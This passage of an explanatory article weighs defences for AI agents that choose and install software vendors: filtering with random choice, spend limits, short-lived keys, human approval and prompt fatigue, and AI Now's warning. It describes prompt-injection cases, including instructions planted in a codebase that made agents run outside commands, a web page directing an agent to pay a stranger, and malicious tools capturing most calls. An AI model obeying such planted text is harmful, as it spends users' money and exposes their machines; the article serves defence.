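In a test of 1,000 requests with eight candidate APIs each, of which two to five were suitable, 99.6% of the APIs the filter returned were suitable. It found 89% of the suitable ones, but only 77% when there were just two. Its list was exactly right for 69% of requests. An API that the filter leaves out cannot be chosen, so if the filter regularly overlooks the same vendor, it creates a new bias.

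Even so, the remedy greatly reduced the bias of GPT-4.1 mini:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| API bias | 0.338 | 0.108 |
| Positional bias | 0.422 | 0.079 |
| Model bias (the average) | 0.380 | 0.094 |

Blankenstein and colleagues did not measure the cost of an even split when one API is better than the others, but an example gives an idea of it. Suppose five login services meet the manager's requirements, one for $20 a month and four for $49. A buyer who compares prices pays $20. An agent that chooses at random picks the cheap service one time in five and pays $43.20 on average. That is less than the $49 paid by an agent that always picks the same expensive service, but more than twice the lowest price.

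Random choice therefore works best as a last step, after the agent has compared price, reliability and anything else the company cares about. Choosing software at random could also leave a company with ten apps using five login services, each with its own bill, access keys and security review. This hardly matters for a single API call, as in *BiasBusters*.

The remedy might also limit attacks, though Blankenstein and colleagues didn't test this. A malicious tool that gets past the filter along with four honest ones would receive 20% of the calls, whereas ToolHijacker's malicious tools often received more than 90%. But an attacker could publish five such tools under different names and receive more than half of the calls.

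### Spend limits and short-lived keys

Spend limits cap the damage from an unwanted charge, as long as the agent can't raise them itself, but they still allow unwanted charges below the limit.

Access keys can have limits too. If a key expires after an hour, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. But an attack that runs during the agent's session can use the key at once, so restricting what the key can do helps more. A key for a test database with invented customers is of little use to a thief. The finished app needs a live key, but the agent that built the app doesn't have to see it.

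### Human approval

Many companies rely on a person to approve the agent's risky actions, which works only if the person can see what is wrong. When a project's package list contains an untrusted source, the agent asks to run a standard command to install everything on it. The command looks harmless because the source appears only in the list. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that the agent's program read the list and show the source before asking for permission. An approval screen for a purchase has a similar problem if it leaves out the alternatives.

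People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. Suppose an agent asks a developer to approve 60 commands a day and one command in 3,000 is dangerous. The developer will see a dangerous one about every 50 working days. AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, calls this "prompt fatigue" and also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. It gives no figures for either, but most people in Zhang and colleagues' study didn't notice the replaced services, which is some evidence that people overlook a model's choices.

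The problem gets worse when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase and sometimes lack a detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An agent can ask the manager or search old orders. Every question takes the manager's attention away from the other agents, so the best time for one agent to ask depends on what all the agents need. In simulations, coordinating the questions cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

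The study covers questions about missing details, not approval of risky actions, and it assumes that the manager always answers correctly, which isn't true of a manager who approves requests out of habit. But the basic point probably still applies, because approval requests that the agent's program could have settled itself use up attention that a dangerous request may need. For instance, a company can let a program approve packages from its own registry and save the manager's attention for a new vendor, a live key or a product that will hold customer data.

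### The login service again

Suppose the manager lets the agent spend up to $50 on the login service, and three things can go wrong. The agent could pick a $49 service over an equally good $20 one because its vendor describes it in superlatives. It could install a malicious package that a changed setup file recommends. Or it could follow an instruction on a web page to pay a stranger $45.

| Defence | Biased pick | Malicious package | Unwanted charge |
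|---|---|---|---|
| Training and detectors | Rarely stop it, since praise contains no command | Stop some | Stop many, but not every attempt |
| CaMeL | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the plan fixes the package and its source | Stops it |
| Approved vendors | Limit it to acceptable vendors | Don't stop it | Stop it, if payments can go only to those vendors |
| Check before installation | Doesn't stop it | Stops wrong names, unknown sources and known vulnerabilities | Doesn't stop it |
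| Comparison on checked facts | Stops it, if price is one of the facts | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Filter and random choice | Makes it less likely | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Spend limit | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Allows it, since $45 is under the limit |
| Human approval | Stops it if the person sees the alternatives | Stops it if the person sees the source | Stops it if the person reads the request |

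The biased pick is the hardest of the three for security software to catch, because it breaks no rule. It wastes $29 a month for as long as the company keeps the service. The malicious package could cost far more, and the defences that best protect the choice of vendor don't stop it. A company therefore needs at least one defence for each column. An approved list, a check before installation and a price comparison would cover all three cases without relying on the model to recognise an attack.

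None of these defences would catch a malicious new version of the correct package from the correct source. Pinning an older version would help until the next upgrade. Running the installation on an isolated machine would protect the developer's computer, but it would not protect customers if the package goes into the finished app.

### AI Now's case against these agents

AI Now thinks such precautions are not enough. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted codebase for security problems. Instructions planted in the code made the agents run the researchers' commands on the user's machine, despite the agents' protections.

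AI Now's attack shows that when an agent inspects a package before installing it, as Opus 4.8 did in Claude Code, reading the code can itself be dangerous if the agent can also run commands.

AI Now advises against using any agent that takes in untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, including the computer it runs on and outside services, or if its output informs security-critical decisions. It also doesn't accept human approval as a solution when developers are hurried or tired. Taken literally, this advice rules out almost every use of a coding agent described so far, because an agent that reads a vendor's guide and installs the vendor's package is both taking in untrusted data and running code.

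There is a good argument for the strict position. AI Now holds that current models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and no test has shown a model that resists every attack. A company that can't tolerate a single breach, such as one that runs a power grid, gains little from an agent that is safe 99% of the time. AI Now's warning mainly concerns national security and critical infrastructure, where this argument is strongest.

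An ordinary company should compare using an agent with what its developers would do without one. They also install packages in a hurry, and many free packages never get a review. If the agent works on an isolated machine with test keys, a reviewed registry and a $50 limit, the company might lose a day's work and $50 in a successful attack. Many companies would accept that risk for a prototype.

A company can also apply AI Now's principle to each agent separately. The first agent reads vendors' pages and returns only a name from the approved list. It has no keys and can't run commands. A second agent installs that vendor's product on the isolated machine. False claims can still bias the first agent, but only towards another approved vendor. The second agent still has to read the vendor's guide, so it remains open to attack and should not hold anything worth stealing. Before the app goes live,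 a person reviews the new dependencies and adds the live keys. AI Now's warning about tired reviewers applies fully to this step, when the app is about to hold real customers' passwords.
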